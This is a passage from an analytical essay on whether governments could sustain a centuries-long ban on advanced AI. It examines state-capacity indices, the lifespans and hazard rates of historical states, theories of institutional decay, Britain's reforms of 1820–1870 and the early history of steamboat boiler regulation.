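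Broadberry and Wallis found that economies became richer mainly because they shrank less often and less severely, while their growth in good years typically slowed. A hypothetical economy that grows by 5% in 55% of years and shrinks by 5% in the rest averages 0.5% growth a year. One that grows by only 3.5% in good years, but has them 85% of the time and shrinks by 2.5% in the rest, averages 2.6%. Broadberry and Wallis think better institutions were the underlying cause of the change.

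In the nineteenth century, most of the measured rise in state capacity came from states adopting institutions they had never had. More recently, the aspects of governance that improved worldwide have differed from the others mainly in how few countries declined. Jiang and colleagues compared each economy's scores in 2004 and 2024 and counted only changes too large to be measurement error. About 7% of economies improved on each of the six aspects of governance that the World Bank measures, but the share that declined varied much more. It was about 0.5% for government effectiveness, which rose worldwide, 8% for the rule of law, which did not, and 12% for citizens' voice and the accountability of governments.

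If the 57 countries that lost state capacity in the Berggruen figures lost an average of five points each, they lowered the world average by about two points, twice as much as it actually rose. The five-point average is assumed, but almost as many countries lost capacity as gained it, so preventing losses would matter a great deal for any plausible average loss. If the pattern holds, a society that wanted to be more competent in a century would gain much by protecting the institutions that already work.

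### Democracy is a separate question

V-Dem's 2026 report finds that the level of democracy the average person experiences is back to where it was in 1978. This figure weights countries by population, so a change in India counts thousands of times more than the same change in Iceland. Berggruen weights all countries equally, which is one reason its average for democratic accountability fell by only one point. The sharpest recent fall was in the United States. *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* (2026) reports that the country's liberal democracy score fell by 24% during 2025, moving it from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries.

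None of this measures whether governments can carry out their decisions. A dictatorship may be better at collecting taxes than an elected government. Still, democracy and state capacity tend to go together in some respects. Of the 20 most efficient governments in the Bertelsmann Transformation Index (BTI 2026), which assesses developing and formerly communist countries, only Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are autocracies. In the published version of *The Lay of the Land*, states that extended the vote to more people also tended to have higher information capacity, but states with more competition between parties did not. A decline in democracy matters for dangerous technology mainly because it can make a government's mistakes harder to expose.

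Political scientists disagree about how much of the democratic decline is real. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because the news often covers threats to democracy. They looked at measures that require less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and by how much, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They did not deny that some countries had become less democratic.

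Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that such indicators miss much of what modern autocrats do. A leader can take over broadcasters and pack the courts well before this shows in election results. They also tested whether experts had become harsher over time and found little sign of it, which makes a large general bias unlikely. Still, the comparison with 1978 depends on experts applying the same standard across almost half a century, so the exact year is less certain than the direction of change.

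The same problem affects the long-run index of state capacity, since O'Reilly and Murphy also rely on V-Dem's experts. For the nineteenth century, hindsight is the more likely bias. A specialist rating the Swedish state of 1820 knows that Sweden became one of the best-governed countries in the world, and may see early signs of competence that Swedes at the time would not have recognised.

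## How often do states end, and does age make them fragile?

Indices of state capacity mostly cover countries that still exist. During a 200-year wait, some of today's states would probably end, and their promises to hold back AI might end with them. Researchers who have compiled the lifespans of past states report averages from roughly 150 to 330 years, depending on what they count. They disagree about whether old states are more likely to end than young ones.

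### The hazard rate

Doctors use survival analysis to study how long patients live, and engineers use it to study how long machine parts last. Both estimate the hazard rate, which is the chance that something ends in the coming year, given that it has lasted until now. If 1,000 states exist in January and three of them end by December, the hazard rate is 0.3% a year. The rate counts only those that have lasted, so it can rise with age even as the number of deaths falls. Far fewer people die at 105 than at 80 because so few reach 105, but a 105-year-old has a much higher hazard rate than an 80-year-old.

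The chance of lasting t years is

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

where H(t) is the sum of the hazard rates over those years. If the hazard rate never changes, it equals 1 divided by the average lifespan m, and the formula becomes S(t) = exp(−t/m). Statisticians call this case memoryless, because a state that has already lasted 500 years has the same chance of lasting another century as one founded yesterday.

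*Goliath's Curse* (2025), by Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, puts the average lifespan at 326 years for states in general and 155 years for empires of more than a million square kilometres, as quoted in Kilian's *The Cost of Greatness* (2025). As an illustration, if the risk of ending is the same every year, a state has a 54% chance of lasting 200 years with the first average and a 28% chance with the second. The United States and China each cover more than nine million square kilometres, well above the million used for empires. If a ban on advanced AI depended on two states with the shorter average lifespan, and their fates were independent, the chance of both lasting 200 years would be only about 8%.

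### What the averages count

Each figure is the average time between a state's recorded beginning and end, so it depends on which states and dates the researcher chose. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) lists more than 440 states from 3100 BCE to 2021. Kemp combined the Seshat databank, the political scientist Rein Taagepera's surveys of empires, a four-volume encyclopedia and a register of states since 1816, then checked most of the entries against other literature. Where historians disagreed about a date, he recorded the earliest and latest credible ones.

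An "end" in this list can be any major change in a state's form, function or sovereignty. Rome's change from a republic to an empire can count, as can a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Kemp used the dates that experts commonly use and did not apply a fixed threshold. He warns that experts in different fields may mean different things by the end of a state.

Other lists give the same places quite different lifespans. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the data from a study by the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman. The study is usually cited as covering 42 empires, but the reprinted list has 41. That list gives the Byzantine Empire 350 years, while Kemp gives it more than 1,000. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) found an average lifespan of 298 years across 168 empires. His list includes Elam, in what is now Iran,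 at around 2,000 years, and Venice at just over 1,000. Kemp left both out of MOROS, along with 28 other polities whose statehood or dates he considered too uncertain.

A few very old states also raise the average age. Half of the empires in Ciliberti's data lasted less than about 210 years, so the typical empire ended well before reaching that age.

Kemp's low figure for the largest empires is surprising, because a state that lasts longer has more time to conquer a million square kilometres. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulated the Old World on a computer and also produced very large states that did not last correspondingly long. But some of the largest premodern empires were confederations of steppe horsemen, which often broke up within a few generations. The four empires that Arbesman's list places in Central Asia lasted about 70 years on average. To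 the extent that such empires lower Kemp's figure, it is a poor guide to how long a large modern state with a permanent civil service will last.

### Do old states become more fragile?

Arbesman found that a constant hazard rate fitted his list of empires well, with an average lifespan of 220 years. Under that model, a 200-year-old empire was as likely to end in a given year as a 20-year-old one.

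Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, reached a different result with far more cases. The team, which included Kemp, studied 324 premodern states from MOROS and, separately, 291 polities from Seshat. In both sets, the hazard rate rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed and then levelled off. A Washington State University press release on the study, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, says the cases span five millennia and reports similar patterns in Europe, the Americas and China. It contrasts states with people, whose risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives past 100. A few states last for a very long time because their risk stops rising.

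Kemp reports in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that this pattern remained when the team left out dynasties. Dynasties could have produced it, since they depend on one family and often fall apart over the succession. The team also ran the analysis with both early and late estimates of when each state began and ended.

A larger sample doesn't fully explain the disagreement with Arbesman, because Ciliberti's 168 empires also fit a constant hazard rate. If the rate is constant, the standard deviation of lifespans should equal their average, and Ciliberti found 310 and 298 years respectively. A statistical test showed no significant mismatch between the data and a constant rate. As he notes, that does not prove the rate is constant, and a general test of fit could easily miss a moderate rise in the first century or two.

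The dispute is mostly about states that lasted only a few decades. If empires faced the same risk of ending at every age and lasted 220 years on average, about eight of the 41 in Arbesman's list should have lasted less than 50 years, but only one did. Scheffer and colleagues found a similar shortage of short-lived states in their own data and concluded that young states are unusually resilient.

Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, offers another explanation, which is that many short-lived states existed but never entered the data. A state that fell within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find. Historians may also have classed it as a rebellion or an interlude, as they often do with the eleven-year English republic. Seshat's snapshots at the turn of each century miss others. Wand therefore assumed a constant hazard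 rate and multiplied it by a chance of discovery that grows with a state's lifespan:

recorded lifespans ∝ exp(−at) × (1 − exp(−bt))

Here, a is the hazard rate, and b sets how quickly a state's chance of entering the data rises with its lifespan. This model fits the MOROS data almost exactly as well as the ageing model. The two were about one point apart on the criterion Turchin's team used to compare causes of state growth, where a gap of ten points rules out the worse model. The ageing model did somewhat better on the Seshat data. Wand does not claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues, who had themselves warned about poorly documented states.

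If Wand is right, the usual averages are too high. In his model, the recorded average can be up to twice the true one, so a recorded average of 326 years could mean a true average as low as 163.

Modern records are much more complete, and they do contain early failures. *Cliophysics*, a study of how long modern political systems last, found that in many countries the failure rate was high for a new system, then fell, then rose again. This supports both Wand's suspicion that young states are less safe than the ancient data suggest and the idea that states become more fragile with age. It is only indirect evidence on premodern states, since a country can change its political system many times without ceasing to exist.

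The two explanations make similar predictions for a state that is already two centuries old, because both imply a roughly constant hazard rate from then on, estimated from the same long-lived states. Their predictions differ far more for a state founded within living memory.

Individual states may keep growing more fragile with age even though the average hazard rate levels off. Suppose half of all new states have a constant hazard rate of 1% a year and the other half a constant rate of 0.25%. After 200 years, most of the fragile half have ended, and the average rate among surviving states has fallen from 0.63% to 0.39%. This effect hides any continued ageing, because the old states in the data are disproportionately those that were sturdy to begin with.

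### Shrinking empires

Territory provides a different kind of evidence. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, described the rise and decline of 14 empires with one equation:

dx/dt = r x (1 − exp(αt))

Here x is the empire's territory, r is its rate of expansion and t is the number of years since its peak, which is negative before the peak. The exponential term represents the burden of administration and coordination, which grows at a rate α. This burden is small in the early years, cancels growth at the peak and then makes the empire shrink. In the best fit for Britain, it grows at 7% a year. Roman and colleagues compare this with the British Colonial Service, which grew at 5–7% a year, from about 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

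The fit is weaker evidence that decline is inevitable. Whenever α is positive, the equation makes every empire shrink eventually, and the researchers picked 14 that did. They also smoothed out sudden losses as probable quirks of the records. One of these was Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822, but Brazil did become independent in 1822. Britain, France, Spain and Portugal also lost their empires without ceasing to be states.

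Ciliberti's larger sample shows a less orderly decline. He measured an empire's size by counting how many modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted longer than average shrank noticeably towards the end, but shorter-lived ones typically stayed near their greatest size until they suddenly fell. Many governments would therefore have had no warning from their empire's size.

### How ageing changes the calculation

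The table compares a constant hazard rate with one that rises evenly from zero for 200 years and then stays level. Both give states the same average lifespan. Both are illustrative, since nobody has measured how the hazard rate changes with age for very large states alone.

| Age of the state when a 200-year wait begins | Average 326 years, constant hazard | Average 326 years, rising hazard | Average 155 years, constant hazard | Average 155 years, rising hazard |
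|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 54% | 65% | 28% | 25% |
| 100 years | 54% | 47% | 28% | 9% |
| 200 years or more | 54% | 42% | 28% | 6% |

Ageing makes a modest difference to the survival of states with the longer average lifespan and a very large difference to those with the shorter one. In the worst case, two states that are already 200 years old have about a 0.4% chance of both lasting another 200 years, compared with 8% if the risk of ending did not change with age.

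Choosing a row for a state is hard because its age depends on the starting date used. The United States belongs in the bottom row if its age is counted from 1789, when its constitution took effect. China is 77 years old if counted from the start of the People's Republic and more than 2,000 if counted from the first emperor.

### When the dynasty ends and the officials stay

In Chinese history, reigns and dynasties ended while much of the system of government continued. Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate from 221 BCE to 1911, half of them within ten years. Dynasties rarely lasted more than 300 years. Yet the civil service examinations that the Sui dynasty introduced around 600 continued, with interruptions, until 1905. When the Manchus took Beijing in 1644, they kept the Ming dynasty's six ministries, and they were holding examinations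 again within two years. A database that counts each dynasty as a new state therefore records the end of a state where officials and taxpayers often experienced a change of ruler, though sometimes after a terrible war.

The Roman East had similar continuity. After the last western emperor lost his throne in 476, the government in Constantinople went on collecting taxes, and in the sixth century it compiled the Roman law that European universities would later teach. Crusaders sacked the city and divided its territory in 1204, but a Byzantine successor state recovered it in 1261. Kemp mentions the great territorial losses of the seventh century, 1204 and 1453 as possible end dates for the eastern empire.

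He separates this kind of ending from collapse, in which a society suddenly loses its government, much of its energy supply and its dense towns. Mycenaean Greece, which collapsed around 1200 BCE, also lost its script. In western Europe, the Roman tax system and professional army gradually disappeared, while the Church preserved some of the learning. A plan that relies on societies getting better at governing can survive the first kind of ending much more easily than a collapse.

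A ban on AI is more fragile than the administrative competence needed to enforce it, because new rulers may keep the tax office but cancel the treaties. The Bolsheviks refused in 1918 to pay the tsar's foreign debts, whereas Russia took over most of the Soviet Union's international obligations in 1991. If knowledge outlives a regime, that includes knowledge of how to build advanced AI, so a revolution could remove the ban and leave people able to build what it prohibited.

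### Is the past a guide to modern states?

State death, the disappearance of a state as an independent country, has become rare since 1945. Stephen Harold Riggins's review *Goliath’s Curse* (Peace Magazine, 2026) gives Kemp's count of 202 states since 1816. Fifty have disappeared, 35 of them violently. Few of the violent cases came after the Second World War. North Vietnam's army conquered South Vietnam in 1975, but when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition restored it within seven months. East Germany joined West Germany peacefully in 1990, and Czechoslovakia split by agreement at the end of 1992.

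Suppose ten states have disappeared since 1945 and about 140 existed at any one time. The hazard rate would then be about 0.09% a year, less than a third of the rate implied by Kemp's average lifespan of 326 years. If that lower rate continued, a state would have an 84% chance of lasting 200 years.

This estimate makes modern states look too durable compared with past ones, because it counts a much narrower kind of ending. If we count a new dynasty or a change from republic to empire as the end of a premodern state, we should also count the revolutions in China in 1949 and Iran in 1979. Eighty years is also a short time to observe a rare event. The period includes no war between great powers, and one nuclear war could end more states in a week than disappeared in the whole period.

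The fates of two states are also not independent if the failure of one can spread to the other. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes Kemp's warning that instability in a superpower could spread across borders, as the 2007–2008 financial crisis did. If two states each have a 28% chance of surviving and their fates are independent, the chance that both survive is about 8%, and the chance that at least one survives is 47%. If they always survive or fail together, both chances are 28%. Shared fates therefore improve the prospects of a long ban that needs both countries, but they make it more likely that no capable government is left. That second risk has changed most since antiquity, when a collapse in one region usually left functioning states elsewhere.

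Kemp treats the modern world as a single "Goliath", his term for a hierarchy that depends on controlling people and resources. He argues that such systems create the conditions for their own downfall. According to Riggins, Kemp puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at 20–50%. If the same yearly risk continued, the chance over 200 years would be between 45% and 84%. Kemp's estimate is a judgement and does not follow from the lifespans of ancient states. Riggins thinks Kemp exaggerates the harm done by inequality and calls the chapters on the future the weakest part of the book, perhaps because past collapses are a poor guide to the future.

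The economist Paul Seabright, also sceptical, finds Kemp's remedies utopian in *Messy versus Tidy* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026). He accuses Kemp of contradicting himself, for instance by writing both that corruption grows over time and that premodern states offered even more opportunities for it. Both can be true if the first describes a single state as it ages and the second compares eras. But if better bureaucracies and accountability now restrain corruption, modern states may age more slowly than ancient ones, which weakens the case for applying the old hazard rates to them.

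Kemp had already conceded some of this in the BBC article, where he says it is unclear whether today's world system follows the premodern pattern. He also stresses that some endings only replaced one elite with another and that others left ordinary people better off. He argues that the premodern record is relevant because inequality, environmental damage and conflict among elites, which may have weakened older states, are still present. The old lifespans are therefore a reason to doubt that today's governments will last for centuries, but they do not show when those governments will end.

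## Why do institutions decay, and what lets some of them reform?

The lifespans of past states show how often governments end, but an institution can stop doing its job long before its state falls. The causes of such decay matter for a long wait because some operate even in peaceful, well-run countries. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter blames the growing amount of resources needed to solve problems, the economist Mancur Olson blames the build-up of interest groups, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama blames insiders who take over the state. Jack Goldstone and Peter Turchin blame a combination of poverty, rivalry within the elite and weak public finances. Some institutions have recovered, as several did in Britain between 1820 and 1870.

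### Solutions that cost more and achieve less

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter argues that societies survive by solving problems, usually by adding something that needs upkeep, such as a new department, another layer of officials or a longer frontier wall. They tend to choose the cheap and effective solutions first, so later ones cost more and achieve less. Suppose a state's first thousand officials bring in ten times what they cost, and its tenth thousand bring in exactly what they cost. The average official still brings in more than they cost, but the state gains nothing by hiring more. When an invasion or drought comes, the state has few reserves and no cheap response left, and some regions may find it cheaper to break away than to keep paying taxes.

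Tainter's main cases are the Roman Empire, the Maya and the Chacoan society of the American Southwest, according to the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, which publishes selections from his book. Rome's early conquests paid for themselves. After Rome seized the Macedonian royal treasury in 167 BCE, its citizens stopped paying the regular war tax. Once the empire stopped expanding, emperors had to support the army mostly from each year's harvests. They covered shortfalls by cutting the silver content of coins from almost 100% under Augustus to less than 5% by about 270 CE. Diocletian, who took power in 284, and his successors restored order with a larger army and civil service, but heavy taxes drove some farmers to abandon their land.

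The pace of Rome's fall doesn't fit easily with Tainter's account. He defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity" (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*). But Ecosophia's *How Civilizations Fall* counts 310 years of decline in the western empire, starting in 166 CE, during which a series of crises each left a simpler society that was stable for a while. If excessive complexity was the main problem, the first simplification should have relieved it. The eastern half also survived for many centuries longer. Tainter later argued that it got through its huge losses in the seventh century by simplifying its army and administration, which suggests that a government can sometimes reverse the process.

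Direct evidence for Tainter's argument is scarce, because nobody has measured what an extra Roman official achieved. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) links it to a mathematical model, but in that model a society runs down the energy in its resources, and Tainter's argument does not depend on any resource running out.

### Interest groups in stable countries

Olson's *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) starts from the difficulty of organising. A handful of steel companies can easily agree to lobby for a tariff, because each will get a large share of the benefit. The millions of people who buy steel goods rarely organise against it, because each loses little and can leave the work to others. Lobbying groups form slowly and seldom disband, so a country that avoids invasions and revolutions accumulates them.

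If a group whose members earn a share s of national income wins a privilege that brings them G and costs the country L, they bear only s × L of the loss. They gain whenever L is less than G/s, so a group with 1% of national income can gain from a privilege that costs the country up to 100 times what the group receives. For a union federation whose members earn half the national income, the limit is twice what they receive, and Olson thought such broad organisations did less harm. Narrow groups also defend the exceptions they have won, which makes laws more complicated and decisions slower.

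Olson's best-known case is Britain after the Second World War. Between 1950 and 1973, income per person grew by about 2.4% a year in Britain, compared with about 5% in West Germany and 8% in Japan. He argued that Britain grew more slowly because it kept its old cartels, unions and lobbies, while dictatorship, defeat and occupation had broken up those in the losing countries.

But countries that are rebuilding or can copy richer ones tend to grow quickly anyway, which could explain much of the gap. Governments can also weaken interest groups without losing a war, as Britain and New Zealand did in the 1980s. Rapid growth also has dangers. Wittmann and Kuehn (2024), in *The Demographic-Wealth model for cliodynamics*, summarise Olson's earlier argument that rapid growth creates newly rich people who want political power to match their wealth, and newly poor people who resent what they have lost.

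### Insiders who take over the state

In *The Origins of Political Order* (2011) and *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), Fukuyama gives two reasons why institutions decay. One is that people naturally favour their relatives and friends, so officials chosen for their ability keep trying to pass their posts and privileges to people close to them. The other is that people become attached to rules and keep them after circumstances have changed. The two often combine, because insiders who profit from an outdated rule defend it.

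One of his cases is the janissaries, the elite infantry of the Ottoman Empire. The sultans took boys from Christian families, converted and trained them, and promoted the ablest. Janissaries could not marry while in service or pass their places to their sons, rules meant to keep them loyal to the sultan alone. In the sixteenth century, under the pressure of war and inflation, the sultans relaxed these rules. The corps grew from about 14,000 men in 1574 to nearly 38,000 in 1609, and many later members were shopkeepers and craftsmen who drew military pay. When Selim III created a rival army on European lines, the janissaries helped depose him in 1807. Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826 by shelling its barracks and killing thousands of its members.

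Some historians reject the view that this was simply decay. In *The Second Ottoman Empire* (2010), Baki Tezcan argues that the janissaries came to limit the sultan's power, somewhat as parliaments limited kings elsewhere. The empire also lasted three centuries after the sultans relaxed the rules. Fukuyama's theory identifies a real temptation, but it does not predict how quickly officials will give in to it or how much damage they will do.

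### Too many candidates for too few posts

Goldstone's *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991) compares the breakdown of states in England, France, Turkey and China. Researchers now call its explanation structural-demographic theory. The process starts when the population grows faster than the land's output, which raises prices and lowers wages. Landowners and employers benefit from cheap labour, so the number of rich and educated families grows, but the number of prestigious posts hardly changes. Disappointed candidates form rival factions. The state's costs rise faster than its tax revenue, and eventually a famine, assassination or riot sets off a wider conflict.

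Turchin and others combine the three pressures into one index:

political stress = popular distress × competition within the elite × weakness of the state

The index is the product of three terms, so doubling all three raises it eightfold. A solvent and respected government can keep the index low even when many people are poor and angry.

Late Qing China fits the theory well. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) describes a shortage of farmland and many educated men whom the civil service examinations had kept out of office. Before the Taiping Rebellion, the government let more candidates pass an examination without creating more posts, according to *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025). The rebellion's leader, Hong Xiuquan, had repeatedly failed the examinations.

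The theory explains much less about how crises turn out. The 2025 study states that it explains why crises arise but not why some end in civil war and others in reform. Another comparison, of 168 crises, found that societies that suffered one harmful consequence of a crisis were not especially likely to suffer the others.

### How far models can support these explanations

In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, James Bennett turned structural-demographic theory into a simulation of the Old World from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Each state has farmers and a small class of warriors, who conquer a neighbouring region if they can outnumber its defenders by 20%. Eventually rivals or distance stop the expansion, but the warriors keep multiplying. When they reach 85% of the number that any one region can support, civil war breaks out and the state splits in two.

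In the model, small, isolated states first collapsed after about 500 years, and their successors collapsed after about 200 because they started with larger populations. Populations grow by 1.35% a year at first and more slowly as the land fills up. If we ignore migration and deaths in war, warriors who start at 0.7% of their maximum number take 500 years to reach 85% of it, and those who start at 28% take 200.

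About 30% of the simulated states ended this way, including all the largest empires, and neighbours conquered the rest. The simulation accounted for 73% of the variation in where large states existed over the 3,000 years. This is impressive for such a simple model, but Bennett chose some of its settings to match history, and the simulation wrongly produced a few enormous empires in medieval Europe. He also made every state equally competent, so the cycles arise without foolish rulers or corrupt officials, but they cannot show whether better government would have prevented the civil wars. The 200-year figure comes from the growth of a hereditary warrior class, so it is a poor guide to modern countries with small families.

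In *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, Lawson and Oak (2014) modelled a state as a group of factions that pool their resources. Each receives a share in proportion to its political power, and a larger share brings more power, so inequality grows. A faction can rebel, which uses up some of its resources but increases its power. With two factions, the weaker one receives a share p of the total if it stays loyal and 0.5 − w if it rebels, where w is the share it loses by rebelling. If w is 0.1, rebelling yields 0.4, so a faction with 45% of the power stays loyal and one with 35% rebels. With many factions, each rebellion leaves less for those that remain loyal, so one rebellion can set off a cascade of others.

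In this model, the state is least stable when its leaders have gathered the most power, which is also when they can best afford wars and monuments. Lawson and Oak support this with examples such as the empire of Alexander the Great, which broke up after his death in 323 BCE. They admit that they selected the examples and did not test the model on a representative set of states. Every state that fell had a period of greatest power, so a proper test would have to include powerful states that did not collapse soon afterwards. They also warn that a society that has never seen a dispute turn into widespread disorder will probably underestimate the danger, which is plausible even without such a test.

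Changing a model's assumptions can also create or remove cycles. In a model Turchin published in 2003, the state collapses and does not return unless something disturbs the system from outside. Wittmann and Kuehn, who work outside his group, changed how the state gains and loses wealth, and their version produces endless cycles for some settings.

Few researchers have tried to find out where structural-demographic theory fails. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found 35 works mainly about the theory, of which 16 applied it to particular cases and only two were meant to test it. In one, Turchin and a colleague concluded that Turchin's own forecast of unrest in the 2010s had come true. The other found conditions that limit the theory's use outside farming societies.

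The wider field depends heavily on one group. Turchin is an author of 44 of the 127 works in the review, and 38 use, describe or discuss the Seshat databank. Relying on shared data is risky. In 2021, several of Seshat's founders retracted a *Nature* paper on the origins of moralising religions after critics showed that missing evidence had been counted as evidence of absence. Using only the observed data reversed the result. But 83 of the works have no connection to Turchin, and he and a colleague have rejected soil exhaustion, a popular explanation of early population cycles. The theory is useful for identifying pressures to watch, but not for predicting when institutions will decay.

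### Why similar shocks end differently

Hoyer and colleagues collected information on more than 150 past crises and found that neither droughts nor epidemics reliably brought states down. Qing China faced similar natural disasters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In the eighteenth, the state moved grain from public granaries to hungry districts and avoided major turmoil. By the nineteenth, officials could draw on their predecessors' knowledge of famine relief, but corruption and neglect had ruined the granaries, and the disasters contributed to a sharp rise in rebellion.

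The Ottoman Empire suffered its worst recorded drought in the 1590s, along with rebellions and disease, and parts of it lost half their people or more. The state survived, which Hoyer and colleagues partly attribute to its irrigation works and systems for distributing food and other resources. In the same decades, the sultans were relaxing the janissaries' rules, so one part of a government can work well while another decays.

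These comparisons are suggestive, but the researchers chose them as illustrations and knew how each ended. The same problem affects the 2025 study of four societies that avoided the worst outcomes: early Rome, nineteenth-century England, Russia under Alexander II, and the United States in the early twentieth century. These cases show that reform is possible but not how often it succeeds. In a policy brief, Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) call such cases rare and say that most past crises led to violence and institutional breakdown. They recommend reducing inequality, strengthening the state's finances and administration, and persuading the rich and powerful to give up some short-term gains.

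### How Britain reformed between 1820 and 1870

In 1819 cavalry charged a crowd demanding political reform in Manchester, and at least 15 people died. Manchester had well over 100,000 inhabitants by 1831 but no member of Parliament of its own, while Old Sarum, which was almost deserted, had two. Rioting followed when the House of Lords rejected a reform bill in October 1831. The following May the king agreed to appoint enough new lords to pass the reform bill, and its opponents gave way. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished many of the constituencies with the fewest people and raised the number of voters in England and Wales from roughly 400,000 to 650,000.

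Most workers still had no vote. The Chartists, a mass movement named after the People's Charter of 1838, demanded the vote for all men, secret ballots and four other changes. Parliament rejected their petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848. An act of 1867 roughly doubled the electorate, though it left out most farm workers and all women. By 1918, five of the Chartists' six demands had become law.

Reform of the British civil service took 16 years. In 1854 two officials, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, published a report that condemned giving government jobs to the friends and relatives of influential people and recommended competitive examinations instead. Many politicians resisted because they used these jobs to reward supporters. Then the mismanagement of the Crimean War turned official incompetence into a scandal, and in 1855 the government created a commission to test candidates.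 Ministers could still choose whom to nominate until 1870, when William Gladstone's government opened most departments to competition.

Public health improved even less smoothly. Cholera killed about 32,000 people in Britain in 1831–32 and more than 50,000 in 1848–49. From 1837 a new national office recorded every death, so reformers could compare death rates across districts. An act of 1848 created a General Board of Health that could intervene where more than 23 people in every 1,000 died each year. Local taxpayers resented the expense and the interference, and Parliament abolished the board in 1858. That summer the stench of the Thames became unbearable in Parliament, and its members quickly passed a law that let London's public works board borrow £3 million for new sewers, which Londoners repaid through a local tax. When cholera returned in 1866, it did most of its damage in the East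 End, which the sewers did not yet fully serve. A new law that year required local authorities to deal with sanitary problems.

Most officials thought foul air caused cholera, but the sewers still worked because they carried waste away from the drinking water. Britain had noticed the pattern of deaths without understanding the cause, and it had abolished an unpopular institution before finding another way to do part of its job. In this case, governance improved through repeated attempts, several of which failed.

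Hoyer and colleagues point out that the British state remained solvent and functional throughout, so it could pay for reforms. The political elite was divided, but much of it preferred concessions to revolution. Britain also had an empire, and millions of people emigrated. Emigration cannot be the main explanation, since a larger share of Ireland's people left, yet Ireland had more political violence later in the century. The study is too generous about some reforms. It presents the Poor Law of 1834 as an attempt to increase support for the poor, but the law restricted help outside the workhouse and caused some of the later protests.

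Ireland is also the strongest evidence against treating these years as a simple success. About a million people died in the famine of 1845–52, while the same government in London controlled relief. Trevelyan, the Treasury official in charge of much of that relief, believed strongly that the state should interfere little with the market. He would soon help design a more competent civil service, but better recruitment would not have corrected the mistakes in relief, which came from what able people believed and from how little political power the victims had.

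Reforms also need later governments to continue them. In Russia, Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861 but made them pay for their land. Revolutionaries assassinated him in 1881, and the monarchy fell in 1917. In Britain, later laws extended earlier reforms. Hoyer and colleagues argue that reform is easiest early on, while the state still has money and the elite can still cooperate. But the rich also gain the most from leaving things alone during that period.

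### What a long, stable delay would do to institutions

Hoyer and colleagues observe that over two or three centuries nearly every society goes through a crisis, an outbreak of violence or a major reform. A 30-year delay of advanced AI could fall within a calm period, but a 200-year delay would probably have to last through at least one upheaval. Structural-demographic theory attributes these upheavals to falling living standards, a surplus of ambitious people and a weak state, rather than to peace itself. A delay might ease the competition for good jobs if advanced AI would otherwise have replaced many professionals, but governments would still have to manage the other pressures.

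Tainter's theory implies that enforcing the ban would become steadily more expensive. Governments would respond to each new way of evading it with another licence, inspection or agency, and the later ones would catch fewer violations for the same money. New technology has often helped societies sustain more complexity, and the ban would rule out one possible source of that help.

If Fukuyama is right, jobs in the enforcement agencies would gradually go to people with connections, and the agencies would keep their original rules even if the danger changed. A peaceful delay would weaken the fear of defeat by a better-organised rival, although elections and a free press could still put some pressure on the agencies to reform.

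Olson's theory is the most troubling for supporters of a long wait, because it implies that stability harms governance. Two quiet centuries would give interest groups time to form around every part of the state, including the ban. Companies with exemptions, professions sheltered from competition and the agencies that enforce the rules would all have reasons to keep the ban, whether or not it was still wise. It could then last while governments became worse at deciding when to end it. Britain reformed without losing a major war, so decay of this kind is not inevitable. But riots, epidemics and a military scandal helped its reformers, and a successful delay would probably have fewer such shocks.

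## Do societies learn to control technologies whose accidents they can survive?

Shocks like those that helped Britain's reformers also led to much of the world's safety law. Boiler explosions and plane crashes killed enough people to make governments act, but few enough that countries could recover and try again. Accident feedback is learning from failures that are visible, frequent and small enough to survive. It has made boilers and airliners extremely safe, but it has worked much more slowly against poisons that take decades to kill. Societies have also usually had to repeat the learning for each new technology.

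### Steamboats

In June 1816 a boiler burst on the steamboat *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio, and scalded most of the crew. Over the next three decades 185 steamboats blew up on America's western rivers and 45 in the rest of the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Most explosions happened at or near a landing. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft, so they stopped when the boat did, while the fires kept burning. As the water level fell, the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

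People knew that steamboat boilers were dangerous long before they understood why they exploded. In 1817 a Philadelphia panel proposed pressure tests and a safety valve locked to keep the crew from tampering with it, but the state legislature ignored the proposal. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and several states followed, but their laws covered only journeys within one state. After an explosion at Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to investigate.

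The institute's researchers watched water boil in a glass cylinder and blew up iron boilers in a quarry. Their experiments disproved two ideas held by many engineers, that water in a hot boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen and that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst the metal. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of it until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of long extracts from it.

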